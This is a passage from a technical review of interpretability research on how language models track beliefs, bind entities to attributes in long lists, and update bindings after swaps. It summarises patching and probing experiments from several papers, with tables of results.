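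To test this, they patched states from a source story, in which the character in the question can see the other character, into a target story, in which the character cannot. The patch worked if the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

| States that they patched | Layers where the patch worked |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | After 31 |
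| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only when applied together. The lookback explanation is that one patch alone leaves a pointer and an address that no longer match. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback. If the model instead moved the information from the sentence to the question over several layers, either patch alone could replace too little of it to change the answer, and applying both would still work.

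Prakash and colleagues can only conjecture what the payload contains. When they stopped the second sentence about visibility from attending to earlier parts of the story, the model produced the predicted answer less often, so that sentence seems to draw necessary information from those parts. They suspect that this information is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model would then use to find that character's drink, but they could not confirm this with only two characters.

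Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested the effect of visibility by changing only the text. In their stories, two people paint a cup in different colours and a third person sees only one of them. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer about the observer's belief in about 99 per cent of cases, in two Qwen models and Mistral-7B. But when the text stated a belief outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), adding a clause about what she saw left the answer unchanged in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Models therefore use visibility to infer a belief but mostly do not need it when the text states one. The experiment changed no internal states, so it supports the need for a visibility step but does not show that the step is a lookback.

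### How far the evidence reaches

Each test in CausalToM uses 80 pairs of stories, and the model answers the questions about all of them correctly. Prakash and colleagues also chose models that were good at the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95 per cent of the time without statements about visibility and 92 per cent with them, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 72 and 31 per cent of the time. The experiments therefore explain how a capable model succeeds, but not which step fails when a model attributes Carla's drink to Bob.

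The same patches gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the mechanism is not specific to one model. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none did so consistently when the story said who could see whom. The researchers traced the binding and answer lookbacks in these longer stories only in Qwen, and could not study the visibility lookback in them. Lists of more than two items would be a harder test, because *Mixing Mechanisms* found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list.

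The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs. Nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so characters either know what a container holds or have no belief about it. The stories therefore test whether a model can track who knows what, but not whether it can represent two conflicting contents for the same container, which matters for reasoning about hypotheticals.

A check on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories, partly fills this gap because it includes false beliefs. In one pair, the answer to the target story was "almond milk" and the answer to the source story was "thrilling plot". Patching the last token in layers 33 to 51 made Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer "oat milk", the other possibility in the target story. The patched state selected an option by its place even though the two stories are unrelated. Patching the visibility sentence and the question also gave a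 pattern like the one in CausalToM.

Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on the benchmark. They also found that the parts of the state that carry the pointer differ significantly between the two sets of stories. The model seems to use the same procedure for both but store the information in different directions. A tool trained to read pointers in restaurant stories might therefore fail on other texts.

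### From beliefs to hypotheticals

False beliefs and hypotheticals both require the model to keep two values for the same object separate. The binding lookback can separate object-value pairings by character, because the character is part of the address. But "suppose the cup were green" has no believer to include in the address, so the model needs some other way to mark the pairing as supposed.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) suggests that much of the machinery is not specific to beliefs. It compares three kinds of outdated information. In one story, Alice sees a food truck and drives away before its owner moves it. In another, someone photographs the truck before the move. The third task is Python code that copies a list and then changes the original. In each task, the model has to give the old value rather than the current one.

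In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same heads across tasks, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signalled that the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Later heads retrieved the answer. To test whether the tasks shared this signal, the researchers measured how it differed between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task and added that difference to the heads' outputs in another. The difference from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the difference from beliefs did, and the difference from code had about three quarters of the effect of the beliefs' own. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, the difference from code had only 23 per cent of the effect on answers about photographs that the photographs' own difference had. The tasks therefore share part of a mechanism, though the model may use further steps for beliefs that this method did not detect.

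Altering the signal also moved the later heads' attention between the truck's old and new locations, as altering a pointer would. But Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that two locations are too few to distinguish a pointer from a general bias towards one location. They propose that this signal selects either the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then finds the word.

Steele and colleagues found a similar division of labour when belief and reality conflict. In one of their texts, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. They gave the model a text with a different object and colour, asked about someone's belief, and took part of the model's state at the end of the question. When they patched this part into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour, the model switched to the colour that Anna believed in, and never gave the colour from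 the other text. The patched part therefore selects belief over reality without encoding a particular colour. The researchers call it a router. They think it may be similar to the pointer of a lookback, but have not tested whether attention uses it that way.

The most relevant evidence on hypotheticals is in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). Using three models of about 3 billion weights each, the researchers gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). They found a part of the state that controlled the choice of colour in one of these contexts, then used it unchanged in the others. It scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on average, on a scale from 0 for a random part of the state to 1 for full control. These models therefore seem to separate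 hypothetical values from real ones in much the same way as they separate beliefs from reality.

The separation sometimes fails. When a text stated both what a person believed and what they might believe, models often made a binding error by answering questions about the possible belief with the actual one.

A model that keeps the situations apart can still fail at inference, as in the shopping example. In the restaurant stories, the model only has to report what Bob believes, not work out what he would serve to a customer who ordered coffee.

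Steele and colleagues found that reporting a value and using it can depend on different parts of a model's state. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. Patching one part of the state always changed the colour that the model reported but never changed who received the object. Patching another part always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less distinct in Falcon3-3B, where the patch that changed the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. The experiment used a single rule and did not test conflicts between a supposed colour and a real one, so it is only indirect evidence about hypotheticals. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will reason from a supposition just because it can report it correctly.

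## How retrieval changes when many entities are listed

The restaurant stories have only two or three characters, so a model can find the right drink from its place in the order alone. This method becomes unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied lists of up to 20 groups, each linking a person or thing to one or two others. They found that in longer lists, models also use the word in the question and a direct pointer to the answer.

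### One patch with three possible answers

To tell these sources of information apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a patch that would produce a different answer for each. In their main example, the target text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. Without patching, the model answers "tea" for the target and "pie" for the source.

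They then copied the state at the last token from the source run into the target run. They chose a layer where this state already contains what the model needs to find the answer, but not the answer itself. The patched model's answer depends on what the state contains.

| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of Ann's group in the source text, second | jam, because Joe's group is second |
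| Lexical | The word in the question, "Ann" | ale, because Ann loves ale here |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, "pie" | pie, although it is Pete who loves it |

If the model still answered "tea", the patch would have had no effect.

### Why a model needs a pointer to the answer

The reflexive mechanism looks circular, since a model that can point to the answer seems to have found it already. It is useful because attention only looks backwards. Suppose the question about the target text is "Who loves tea?" A lexical search for "tea" would have to match something in the state at "Tim", which comes too early to contain anything about tea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model takes a longer route:

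1. While reading the list, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" into the state at "tea".
2. When the question mentions "tea", the model attends to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer travels to the last token, where the model uses it to attend to "Tim" and fetch the name.

To test this route, they blocked attention between particular tokens in texts about objects in boxes. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came second, they stopped the question's word from attending to any object or box in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. These results are consistent with a lexical search needing only the word in the question, while a reflexive search must first get a pointer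 from the list.

In the main example, "pie" is also the right answer to the source text, so the patched model might answer "pie" because the copied state already contained that word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source text so that Ann loves cod, which nobody in the target text loves. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when patched at the chosen layer, but it did when patched one layer later, so the first result cannot be due to a general tendency to avoid words that are missing from the text.

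### The middle of the list

The main experiments used nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. The ten tasks used texts about, for example, musicians and their instruments or drivers and their destinations. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and the other two mechanisms became much more important. The reflexive mechanism dominated if the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism dominated if it came last. Both contributed if the answer was the middle item of three.

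Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism picked out, and they became rarer with distance from it. In the middle of a list, the positional signal therefore seems to encode something like "around tenth" rather than "tenth".

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a separate study of Gemma models, found a similar blur when a text removes an object from a box. Removing the object also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, and this effect depended on how close the boxes were in the text. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples, so the blur may depend on how a task is presented.

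Adding groups to a list also lengthens the text, so either the number of groups or the length of the text could have caused the change. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as a list of 20. The padding made little difference, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text. Probes could easily decode a group's position from the model's states if it was first or last, but the states for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. This may explain why the number of groups mattered.

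These results come from patched runs, in which the three mechanisms point to different groups, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was stronger in a task, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer both pointed to. An imprecise positional signal is therefore not enough to cause a binding error, but it makes the model depend more on the other two signals.

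### Adding up the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised their findings in a formula for the score that a model gives to the candidate answer in group *i*:

score(*i*) = *a* · N(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *b* · [*i* = *L*] + *c* · [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is the height at *i* of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on *P* with width σ. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each add a spike to a single group. The weights *b* and *c* can differ from group to group. The width depends on where *P* falls in a list of *n* groups:

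σ = α(*P*/*n*)² + β(*P*/*n*) + γ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated all the weights, along with α, β and γ, from patched runs. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a neighbouring group can score highest. Suppose *a* is 15, both spikes are 3, and σ is 3 in the middle of a list of 20. A patch makes the positional mechanism point to group 10, the lexical mechanism to group 11, and the reflexive mechanism to group 16.

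| Group | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |

Group 11 scores highest because the positional signal is almost the same for groups 10 and 11, so the lexical spike determines which scores higher. At the start of the list, where σ might be 0.5, the same spike would be too small to change the result. If the positional mechanism pointed to group 1 and the lexical mechanism to group 2, group 1 would score 12.0 and group 2 would score 4.6.

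In the same example, neighbouring groups can also win without a spike. With the positional signal alone, groups 9 and 11 would together be 1.8 times as likely as group 10 after the softmax. In an ordinary text, where all three mechanisms point to group 10, that group would have a score of 8.0 and a probability of about 98 per cent. But if the lexical signal pointed to group 11 instead, perhaps because the names in the two groups were similar, their scores would be almost tied at 5.0 and 4.9.

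### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches on Gemma 2 2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R* in a list of 20, using texts about musicians. They held back some of the combinations for testing. They compared the predicted and actual probabilities using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

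| Version of the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position as a single spike | 0.85 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Equal probability for every group | about 0.5 |
| Position alone, as a single spike | 0.44 |

The last row represents the earlier view that models retrieve items purely by position. It scores worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, which lowers the similarity when the model's answers are spread out. But the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 exaggerates the importance of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, since allowing the positional signal to blur closes much of it. The rest of the gap depends on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came first, removing the reflexive term lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term made almost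 no difference. The full formula fitted Qwen2.5 7B nearly as well, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 on two tasks.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that a lexical signal grows stronger when it falls close to the group that the positional mechanism favours, and weaker when it falls close to the group that the reflexive mechanism favours. The formula cannot represent this interaction because it only adds terms. It still fits the averages well, but averages over 150 patches can hide a good deal of variation between texts.

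Addition is a natural way for attention to combine signals, because a head's score for a token is a sum over the parts of the query and key. Lee and colleagues found that the lexical part of this sum, which depends on the word itself, usually takes up 9 or 10 dimensions, while the order part takes up 2 or 3. In one text they analyzed this way, the order part gave some of its score to one wrong box and the lexical part gave some to another. Such partial mistakes may not be visible in the head's final attention.

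### Long texts and "lost in the middle"

Most real documents put other material between the facts a reader needs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated this by inserting filler sentences with nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups in their lists of boxes. They tested Gemma 2 2B with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, or about 10,000 tokens in all.

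The balance between the mechanisms hardly changed until the text was more than ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism became slightly more influential, though its signal blurred further. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

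Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information from the beginning or end. If the lexical signal weakens where the positional one is vague, the model has little information left for finding the right answer. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used one small model and measured which signal controlled its patched answers, not how often its ordinary answers were wrong. The lexical signal was also weakest across most of the first half of the list, which is not quite the same as the middle.

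*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on a mathematical analysis of the architecture. It argues that the beginning and end of a text influence a deep transformer's output more than the middle does, even before training. In Qwen2-0.5B, this U-shaped pattern persisted through the first 100 steps of training, and the dip in the middle became relatively deeper. Learned binding mechanisms cannot have caused a pattern that exists before training. But this general bias could partly explain why a trained model's positional signal is poor in the middle, so the two explanations are compatible.

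The effect of position is much smaller in recent models than in earlier ones. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and tested that document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier work had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Most models still did somewhat better when the document came first or last. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Two DeepSeek models were affected less when they reasoned at length before answering.

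The smallest of these gaps, 2.1 points, may be partly noise. It amounts to about ten of the 500 questions in each language, and some gap between the best and worst of five scores would appear by chance alone. Parapar (2026) found in *Lost in the Evidence?* that small sets of topics can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. According to the review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the pattern also differs between models, with some favouring the beginning of a text and others the end.

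*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even when the text nearly reached the model's input limit. But finding one distinctive fact in a long text, where the words in the question match only one passage, is easier than telling apart 20 facts of the same form. Good results on the first task do not show that a model's positional signal is precise enough for the second.

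### How position encoding shifts the balance

How much a model relies on position also depends on how its attention encodes position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, like earlier researchers studying binding mechanisms, tested models that use RoPE, a method that rotates queries and keys according to position, in every layer. Many newer models treat position differently in different layers. In one common design, local layers use RoPE but let a token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, while global layers cover the whole text without position encoding.

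Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 open models, 13 with RoPE throughout and 9 that varied the encoding. They used lists of 20 groups and 29 combinations of task and question. For each model, they divided the number of answers that followed the positional mechanism by the number that followed the lexical or reflexive one. This ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with RoPE throughout and at most 0.53 in the others. It was highest in Qwen2.5 72B (1.85) and lowest in Gemma 4 2B (0.28).

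The two groups are close together at the boundary, and they separate only in the average across tasks. The models also differ in training data, size and much else, so Enouen and Galhotra made a cleaner comparison using three models that another team had trained in the same way, each with 665 million weights. The full version uses RoPE and attends to the whole text in every layer. The windowed version also uses RoPE in every layer, but half its layers attend to only 128 tokens. The hybrid has the same windows but no position encoding in its global layers. Enouen and Galhotra patched each model on lists of boxes, and trained probes to predict a box's place in the list, or the object in the box, from the state at the box's letter.

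| | Full | Windowed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional answers (%) | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Lexical answers (%) | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Ratio | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe accuracy, place (%) | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Probe accuracy, object (%) | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Removing the encoding from the global layers reduced reliance on position, but the windows alone did not. All three ratios are low, partly because this task favours lexical retrieval, so only the differences between the models are informative.

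In the hybrid, layers that receive explicit position information attend only to a small window of text, while layers that attend to the whole text have to infer position. The probes suggest that this may make it harder to form precise ordering IDs, and the model may learn to rely more on words instead. If so, narrower windows should increase this reliance, but Enouen and Galhotra have not tested this.

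The shift improves some kinds of retrieval and worsens others. In versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 80.8 per cent when it had to return several values for one key, while the full version scored 35.0. The full version did better when the models had to choose between competing keys. In that test, a long text contained four keys, each made of four hyphenated words and paired with a number, and the model had to give the number for one key. When the keys had no words in common, the full version was right 97.0 per cent of the time and the hybrid 88.2. When they shared two of their four words, accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent for the full version and 57.4 for the hybrid.

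Enouen and Galhotra also counted how often a wrong answer was the number of another key, which is a binding error. They did this for versions with further training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Multiplying those shares by the models' error rates gives the approximate percentage of all questions that ended in a binding error:

| Words shared by the keys | Full | Windowed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
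| 0 of 4 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| 1 of 4 | 7 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 of 4 | 15 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 of 4 | 25 | 28 | 51 |

These figures support the link between mechanism and error better than accuracy does. The windowed version was much less accurate than the full one, although both relied on position about equally. But about half of the windowed version's wrong answers contained none of the four numbers and were mostly meaningless repetition. Its rate of binding errors was closer to the full version's than to the hybrid's.

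It is unclear exactly how position helps with similar keys, since a model has to recognise the right key before it can use its position. The three models are tiny by current standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of large models. Even at larger scale, though, findings about binding in RoPE models may not hold in the same proportions for newer designs.

The three mechanisms may not cover every architecture either. Enouen and Galhotra briefly tested three models that replace much of their attention with other ways of carrying information forward. In two of them, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0-H 1B, nearly half the answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions.

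### Two numbers instead of one

Each group in the lists so far states a single fact. When a text states several facts about each person, models seem to use the grid that Dai and colleagues found in 2026, which has one axis for entities and one for relations. Their texts describe three people or things with four relations each, so the grid has twelve cells with one attribute in each.

They propose that a model finds an attribute by combining the entity's number with the relation's number. In one text, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question pairs Sean with Perm as an example and asks for the matching city for Jose, without mentioning birth or residence. The model has to take the relation's number from "Perm" and the entity's number from "Jose", which together identify the cell that contains Berlin.

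Dai and colleagues tested this by shifting the relation's number at the example, the entity's number at the name in the question, and each of the two numbers at the last token. Each shift lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the cell corresponding to the new numbers. The last token therefore seems to carry both numbers, as it carries a single ordering ID in a simple list.

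They also moved the state at an attribute to points across the plane of the grid. The attribute's score was highest inside its own cell and declined smoothly outside it. This looks like a two-dimensional version of the blurred positional signal in long lists, and it would make attributes in adjacent cells the easiest to confuse. But with only three entities and four relations, the grid has few interior cells, so the experiment cannot show whether the numbers become less reliable in larger grids.

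The grid does not depend on every entity having the same four relations. Dai and colleagues tried 13 arrangements in which some relations were missing or differed between entities, and a linear formula still recovered the numbers, explaining about 95 per cent of their variance. But a formula fitted to texts about one subject, such as cities, often recovered the numbers poorly from texts about another, such as jobs, until the researchers added a correction to the states. They calculated a separate correction for each cell and acknowledge that it may itself contain part of the number, so the improvement is weak evidence that the grids for different subjects share a structure.

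### Whether the accounts compete

The grid and the mixture of three mechanisms mostly describe different parts of one process. The mixture describes the kinds of information a model uses to reach its answer. One kind is positional, and the grid describes how it is organised when an entity has several attributes. A lookback can use any of this information as its pointer.

Each study's design also hides what the other account describes. In the lists of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, every group has the same relation, so a second axis could not appear. Dai and colleagues avoided direct questions such as where Jose now lives, because a model might answer them by matching the wording of the text. This makes the grid easier to see but removes much of what a lexical search could use. They acknowledge that they did not study how the grid interacts with other mechanisms.

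The accounts could still differ on what the positional number counts. Zhou's experiments with people and dishes suggested that it counts facts rather than people. But Dai and colleagues included texts that return to the first person after introducing the second, and they could still read the entity and relation numbers from the model's states. This supports the view that the number counts entities, though it tested only what the states contain. A patch that made the group's place, the entity's number, the word and the pointer each predict a different answer would show which of them the model uses.

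The mixture conflicts with the older claim that models retrieve items by position alone. The evidence for that claim came mainly from lists of two or three groups, where nearly every group is at the beginning or end. The positional mechanism works best in those positions.

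## How models handle a binding that the text changes

In the lists and stories discussed so far, every pairing stays the same. In many texts, pairings change later, such as when a character moves house or a program assigns a new value to a variable. A model then has to rebind, which means using the new pairing instead of the old one.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how models handle changed bindings using short texts about boxes. In one text, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes S and R. The correct answer to what Box R contains is then the sock. They compared two hypotheses about how a model finds this answer.

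Under a global update, the model rewrites its record of the whole scene when it reads the swap, so it would hold the pairings R–sock, S–rabbit and T–toy before it reads a question. Under an update at readout, the model keeps the original pairings, stores the swap of R and S separately, and applies it only when a question depends on it.

To carry out a global update, a transformer would have to write a second set of pairings at or after the swap sentence and then use those instead of the originals. It cannot correct its earlier states, because the state at "rabbit" can't receive information from a later sentence.

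### Applying a swap at readout

Oh and Demberg describe the update at readout as a change to binding IDs. Suppose the IDs of the three boxes and their objects are 1, 2 and 3. A swap of boxes *i* and *j* defines a rule ρ for converting one ID into another:

ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i*, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other box

The question about Box R starts with ID 1. The rule converts 1 into 2, and the object with ID 2 is the sock. For Box T, the rule leaves 3 unchanged, so the answer is still the toy. The states at the three objects never change.

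To test this, Oh and Demberg patched states between texts that differed in one item, such as the object or one of the boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the text. Information about the two boxes had its effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards. If the model had stored "sock" with Box R again at the swap, information about the sock should also have passed through that sentence.

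This does not rule out a global update, because the model could have written "Box R: second object" at the swap and fetched the word itself later. In a further experiment, Oh and Demberg patched the state at the full stop after the swap and asked about each box in turn. If the model had written a complete new record there, the patch should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only one. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for every box.

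The comparison with the colon is not very informative, because a late enough patch at the last position always changes the answer. The narrow effect at the full stop is better evidence, though the model could have spread a new record over several words of the swap sentence. The results favour an update at readout and were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

### The heads that redirect the search

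Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads involved, using a form of patching that changes only what one head passes to another. They describe five groups, which work in this order:

1. Binding anchors write information about a box into the residual stream.
2. Swap position transmitters carry that information along the swap.
3. Position updaters use it to attend to the box whose contents the model now needs.
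4. Dereferencers read the resulting ID and act as the pointer.
5. Answer retrievers attend to the object with that ID and raise its score.

To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored higher than the other candidates.

| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Kept heads only | Random heads |
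|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the right object's lead over the other candidates was 8.87 in the full model but only 2.76 with the selected heads alone. Other heads therefore contribute to the answer, even though the model can usually find it without them. The final selection included no binding anchors in this model, perhaps because the residual stream already held the information they would supply.

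To test the pointer, Oh and Demberg used a source text that lists Box S before Box R, so after the swap Box R contains the first object listed. They copied the dereferencers' attention pattern into the original text, where the first object is the rabbit. The score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged score by almost 900. In a control whose source text had new objects in the original order, the score of that text's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26.

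The control is weak because attention weights alone cannot transfer the word "egg" to another text. Also, Box R held the rabbit before the swap, so a patch that only cancelled the swap would have raised the same score. Testing a patch with the toy in Box T as the target would show whether patching redirects the model or only cancels the swap.

Oh and Demberg also changed the IDs inside the dereferencers. If these heads match an ID in the query with one in the key, changing only one of them should move the heads' attention to another object. Changing both should leave it where it was, as in Feng and Steinhardt's ID swaps. The figures below show how far attention moved towards the other object, on a logarithmic scale.

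| What they changed | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaved as predicted. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern only faintly, so the clear evidence for matching comes from a single model. In the Llama models, only the keys had much influence, and changing the query as well did not restore the original attention. These models also seem to rebind at readout, but they may represent the request for an ID in a form that this method missed.

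### Gathering several changes at once

Oh and Demberg's conclusion agrees with that of *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, in which Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied longer texts. Each text describes seven boxes, then gives up to 12 instructions to put an object in a box, remove it or move it elsewhere. It ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Most experiments used CodeLlama 13B, with further tests on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

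Tang and colleagues trained probes on the model's state at the final "the". Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 0.9 accurate (chance is 0.5), while probes for which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 (chance is 0.12). That state therefore has information about the queried box but no good record of the whole scene.

But by then the model no longer needs information about the other boxes. A more relevant test probed the box numbers within the instructions, where a running record would have to be. The probe found only 29 per cent of the objects that were in the box at that point, and just 13 per cent of the objects it reported were really there. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51 and 15 per cent. A record could still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

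In both models, the probes could decode earlier and final contents at around the same layers, which suggests that the models gather the relevant changes in parallel. If they applied the changes one by one after reading the question, earlier contents would appear in earlier layers.

This method needs some way to cancel an old pairing. For removals, Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a "remove tag" to the object. Erasing the tag at the object often brought the object back into the answer. A probe could also read the tag at the box number, but erasing it there did not change the answer. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the object, not its pairing with a particular box. This predicts three kinds of error, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

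| Text | CodeLlama 13B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1 and put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two cases. It worked in only 24 per cent of the failures where CodeLlama left out the peach, probably because the model must also represent that the peach was put back. The original tests could not reveal these errors because each object appeared in only one box, so removing it everywhere gave the right answer.

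On the full task, without worked examples, CodeLlama listed a box's exact contents at most 32.7 per cent of the time, so the researchers looked for the sequence across layers only in texts that the model answered correctly. With two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B did much better, but its accuracy fell from 91.3 per cent after one change to the box to 57.3 per cent after seven.

### Evidence for a running state

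Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, reached a different result with small models they trained on the task. The models, most of which had 160 million weights, read up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the full arrangement after each one.

The models did not work through the changes in order. They combined neighbouring changes, then combined the results, and so on through the layers:

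*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄ = (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₃*a*₄)

The number of changes covered doubles with each round, so eight changes take three rounds instead of eight. Li and colleagues inferred this from patching and probes. In the patching experiments, the stretch of early text that no longer mattered grew exponentially with depth, and the probes showed a similar pattern. Some models used a variant that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements. These models usually did less well on long sequences.

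| | Oh and Demberg | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General language models | General language models | Small models trained on the task |
| Changes | One relevant swap | Instructions that name the objects | Long series of rearrangements |
| Required answer | One object | Contents of one box | Full arrangement after every change |
| Main finding | Swap applied at readout | Relevant changes gathered in parallel | Changes combined in groups |

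Li and colleagues show that a transformer can keep an up-to-date record of a whole scene. But their training required this, whereas ordinary text rarely requires the full arrangement after every sentence. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects also matters. After "remove the jar", a model can tag the jar without working out what else is in the box. It can't use this shortcut when two boxes are swapped, because the instruction names no objects.

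Dai and Fan (2026) found evidence that larger models carry some state forward. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, they tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. When they replaced the internal states at the end of one history of object moves with those from another, the models shifted where they placed the objects, although the original text was still readable. The states at the end of the history therefore carry information that the models use later. This information could be the objects' current places, but a record of recent changes would have the same effect, so the result does not decide between the two hypotheses.

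### Two swaps in a row

A model that updates the binding at readout needs only one conversion if the text makes one swap. Suppose the text about the rabbit, sock and toy continues with a second instruction, to swap the items in Box S and Box T.

| Box | At the start | After swapping R and S | After swapping S and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | rabbit | sock | sock |
| S | sock | rabbit | toy |
| T | toy | toy | rabbit |

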